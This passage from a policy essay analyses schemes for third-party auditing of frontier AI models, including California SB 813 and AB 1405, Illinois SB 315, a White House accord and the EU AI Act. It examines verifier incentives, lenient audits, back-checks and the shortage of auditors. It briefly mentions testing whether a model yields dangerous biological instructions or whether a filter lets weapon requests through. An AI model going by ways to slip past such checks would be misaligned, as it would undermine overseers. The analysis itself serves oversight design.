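The same clause might prohibit a vigilant incentive. A payment that Tarn loses for missing a fault depends on whether its verdict was right, much like the pay for accuracy in Gujarat. But Tarn could lose the payment only after passing a faulty model, so a lawyer might argue that the amount depended on the result. California would need to settle this before trying such a payment.

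Under SB 813, a designated verifier risks losing only its designation. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending the designation, and must consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, poor records, false statements and failure to follow appropriate standards. The bill does not list missing a dangerous fault as a ground, though it could count as conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence.

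This threat is probably too weak to make Tarn check thoroughly. The state pays Tarn nothing, so the designation has to provide the whole incentive. If skipping a thorough check saves Tarn $1 million and the discovery rate is 10%, the designation must be worth more than $10 million to deter this. At a 10% interest rate, it would have to add over $1 million a year to Tarn's profit, even though nobody has to hire a designated verifier.

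Losing registration under AB 1405 would be more serious. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, and the agency can remove auditors that break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General. But the rules mostly concern independence, honesty and the treatment of staff, so Tarn could probably skimp on testing without breaking them, as long as it did not misstate what it had done.

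Legislators also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred this for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so Tarn's biologist could apply to Norwood the day after it ends.

California would learn of failures that a verifier missed mostly by chance. A designated verifier must report each year on its methods, funding and any governance changes, but not on failures it missed. The first of these reports will arrive at least a year after the first designations. People can report misconduct by registered auditors to the agency, and auditors may not retaliate against whistleblowers, which gives the biologist some protection. An existing California law also requires developers to report certain incidents.

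Neither California law requires back-checks, and the agency would struggle to afford them. The agency estimated that running a July 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). In the earlier illustration, one back-check of an AI model cost $5 million.

### What a certificate is worth in court

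SB 813 originally offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version under which the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care that Fathom favoured in lawsuits over injury or property damage. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source.

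Legislators dropped the presumption when they removed certification from the Attorney General. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Courts can often consider a defendant's precautions anyway, so this wording may add little.

An example shows how much the difference could matter to Norwood. Suppose there is one chance in ten that someone will misuse its model and that the victims will sue Norwood for $100 million. Without a certificate, the victims would win half the time, so Norwood expects to lose $5 million. The other chances of winning below are also invented:

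| Protection | Victims' chance of winning | Value of the certificate to Norwood |
|---|---|---|
| Audit counts as evidence | 45% | $0.5 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 30% | $2 million |
| Ball's safe harbour | 0% | $5 million |

If an audit costs $1 million, Norwood would buy one for the presumption or the safe harbour, but not for the protection California enacted. More developers would therefore take part if the protection were stronger, as supporters of stronger protection argue.

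But stronger protection also makes a lenient verifier more valuable. If every licensed verifier's certificate brings the same $5 million benefit, Norwood will prefer the verifier most likely to issue one. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Even if the verifier's check was careless, the certificate makes it harder for an injured person to win compensation.

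California's weaker protection has the advantage that a court can ask how good the audit was. The victims' lawyers could demand Tarn's records and show that it ran a test once when ten runs would have exposed the fault. They could also use the audit against Norwood if Tarn had reported a danger that Norwood ignored. A careful audit would then be more useful to Norwood than a careless one, which gives it some reason to hire a careful verifier.

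Such lawsuits could also reveal missed failures, but a safe harbour would stop many of them before they did. Lawsuits also come after the harm, take years and depend on judges and juries understanding technical evidence.

The value of California's protection also depends on which standards the agency identifies. If the agency identifies a standard that mainly requires policies and records, Norwood could cite a successful audit even if nobody had tried to get dangerous instructions out of its model.

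### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires an independent audit every year. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify Illinois as the first state to require such audits.

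The duty begins in January 2028 and applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These maximum penalties are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. A developer strongly opposed to an audit could afford to pay them.

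The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of models the developer uses only in-house. Such an audit is broader than testing a released model, and closer to the company-wide examination that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

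But the developer writes the framework. If Norwood promises to "assess" biological risks and does so badly, Tarn may truthfully report that Norwood kept its promise, and it has missed no violation even if the model is dangerous. If Tarn lost a payment for missing violations, it would have a reason to check Norwood's compliance carefully, but not to look for dangers that the framework leaves out.

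The penalties are too small to create much pressure for leniency. A bad audit might bring Norwood a fine and some embarrassment, but the annual audit doesn't decide whether a particular model can be released, so Norwood has less reason to look for a lenient auditor than it would if a failing report delayed a valuable product. Weak penalties make honest reporting easier, but they also give Norwood less reason to be safe.

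Illinois is more likely than California to discover poor checks. According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and both also go to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

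Officials could therefore compare each year's audits with the incidents that followed, though this would not reveal failures that caused no incident. If Tarn passed Norwood's security controls in March and thieves used an obvious gap to copy the model in June, people would ask what Tarn had checked. Tarn might lose clients, but it could not lose a licence because the scheme does not issue them, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue.

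Illinois could move towards a vigilant incentive by holding the audit fee and releasing it only if no missed violation came to light within a few years. The fee alone would probably be too small. If Norwood paid $2 million and a thorough check cost Tarn an extra $1 million, Tarn would gain financially from the thorough check only if more than half of missed violations were discovered. Illinois would need to add its own money, or repeat enough of the auditors' work to find more than half of what they missed.

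### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including dangers from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

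The accord requires more of a verifier than the Illinois law does in one respect, because an auditor that assesses whether controls work has to test them, not just compare the company's conduct with its promises. Suppose Norwood faithfully uses the filter described in its framework, but the filter lets through most requests for help with a weapon. Norwood might pass the Illinois audit but fail an honest audit under the accord.

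However, the accord does little to ensure an honest audit. Desai (2026), who heads an assessment firm, points out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real. A company could keep its promise by hiring a team of experienced attackers or by hiring a firm to review its paperwork.

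The timetable also makes it easy to comply in form only. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for the controls in place. They also aim to have the board committees meet by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

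An auditor that starts work before standards exist may end up helping to write them. Desai also warns about this, because a firm that helped design a company's controls will find it awkward to report that they do not work.

The accord contains neither a bounty nor a vigilant incentive. The auditor reports to the directors of the company that hired it, so the government may not see a poor report, let alone discover what the auditor missed. Independent directors have some reason to want the truth, since a disaster could ruin the company. But they also want the company to beat its rivals, and people outside it would bear much of the damage from the worst disasters.

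The signatories left open the possibility of making these steps law. If Congress did so, a duty to send the government the full audit reports and keep a copy of each tested model would be more useful than another deadline for hiring auditors, because officials could then choose some cases to recheck.

### Pending federal bills and other schemes

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news outlet Transformer, the revised version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. It would leave stronger state laws in place, so the audits in Illinois could continue.

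Blocking a model punishes the developer, not the verifier that passed it, so the power to block is neither a bounty nor a vigilant incentive. It could make a failing report more serious for developers and so increase the reward for leniency. But government evaluations could also serve as back-checks if the regulator tested models that private verifiers had already passed, recorded what the verifiers missed, and acted on it.

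Congress has also considered private verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, puts independent verification in the same part as transparency and whistleblower protection. The combination makes sense because verifiers' employees can expose careless checks.

Connecticut has chosen a pilot scheme. This would be a relatively cheap place to try a bounty or a vigilant incentive, though a pilot is neither in itself. The state would learn little by measuring only how many developers joined and how satisfied they were, because the medical device programme has already shown that companies will use a convenient private audit. It could learn more by planting faults for the verifiers to find or by repeating some of their tests.

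Virginia has not yet created a scheme. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors and to recommend legislation, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia could include back-checks and forfeitable payments in the licence from the start, which is easier than adding them after verifiers have built their businesses around other rules.

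The EU AI Act uses private verifiers called notified bodies for some high-risk systems, including certain biometric ones. The company selling the system generally chooses and pays the notified body. National authorities can suspend or withdraw a body's designation, a penalty similar to California's, but there is no bounty and no payment to forfeit. The authorities discover missed failures largely through incidents and their own inspections.

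The European Commission's AI Office, not notified bodies, supervises general-purpose models such as Norwood's, and it can draw on a scientific panel. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to Stan. This arrangement is closer to direct regulation with expert help than to a regulatory market.

### Reasons for starting with private verifiers

Supporters argue that governments cannot check advanced AI on their own. California expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on administering auditors, which would not pay for a large team of frontier AI experts. Private verifiers can charge developers for the work and hire staff without waiting for a state budget. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment organization, supported the two California bills as a "thoughtful and durable framework" for safety and accountability.

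They also hope that private verifiers will keep up with the technology better than detailed laws would. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, so it can recognize a new testing method without a vote in the legislature. But California's schedule looks slow. Its register will open more than two years after the governor signed the law, while the companies in the White House accord gave themselves three months to hire auditors. Speed is an advantage of voluntary schemes, though auditors who are hired quickly may not check quickly.

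Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes his California bill, SB 813, as a "voluntary flexible framework". A voluntary scheme lets verifiers develop their methods before anyone's business depends on passing. Under SB 813, the agency would also have to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere, as far as practicable. A developer audited in Illinois could then use much of that audit in California, which would lower the cost of joining. But if both states accept the same audit, a fault the verifier misses in one state also goes unnoticed in the other.

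However, a reckless developer that stays out under SB 813 forgoes only a little evidence that it could use in a future lawsuit. If most participants are safe anyway, verifiers will find few failures, and the state may conclude that the scheme is working. In Bova and colleagues' model, verifiers become complacent under these same conditions.

Transparency Coalition compares AI verifiers to accounting firms, which stake their reputation on the accounts they approve. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. But the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving those books for years before Enron failed. AI verifiers under the current laws would face less risk, because a missed danger is less likely to become public than a bankruptcy.

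Critics worry that developers will shape the rules as well as choose the verifiers. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, but the agency consults consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate". The groups need the engineers because they know where systems fail. But the engineers also know which tests would delay their employers' products, and competitors can agree on an easy standard.

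The software industry association BSA also has objections. It welcomed amendments on 24 August that removed a planned state commission and state-written safety standards from SB 813, but it still called a single-state framework "premature". BSA has an interest in lighter regulation, but its concern about timing is partly justified, because the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

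That is a good reason not to give developers strong legal protection for passing today's tests, but a weaker reason to delay checking, because verifiers can improve their methods only by using them. A state could require audits now and treat the results as limited evidence. SB 813's cautious wording on lawsuits fits this approach better than the presumption it replaced.

### Too few qualified verifiers

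All of these schemes need people who can find faults in the most advanced models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that there were a few hundred full-time specialists, with many different skills. If each of the six companies in the White House accord wanted 20 of them for a thorough audit at the same time, 120 would be busy before any state scheme had begun.

Brundage and colleagues recommend their lowest level of assurance as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Meeting even these goals requires training many more auditors quickly without lowering standards. If governments require audits before there are enough competent verifiers, companies will meet the deadline by hiring less competent ones.

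Accountants are the most likely source of extra staff. They already know how to sample records, document evidence and deal with clients who dispute their findings. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. The Board would investigate complaints about their AI audits.

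This makes sense for checking whether Norwood followed its procedures, but an accountant may not know how to get dangerous biological instructions out of a model. Desai argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Teams could include both. Desai cites a new service that combines a standard review of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, which the assessors repeat every three months.

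Verifiers need frequent testing because their skills go out of date. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A verifier that was thorough when California designated it could be mediocre two years later, even if it still runs all the same tests.

A shortage has one advantage. If Tarn has a waiting list, it can replace Norwood with another client at little cost, so a failing report no longer costs it $5 million in future business. Experienced evaluators may therefore be unusually well placed to insist on wide access and publish unwelcome findings. Their position will weaken as new firms enter the market, and the firms that most need clients will be tempted to offer easier audits. Many new firms may have entered by 2029, when California plans to open its register.
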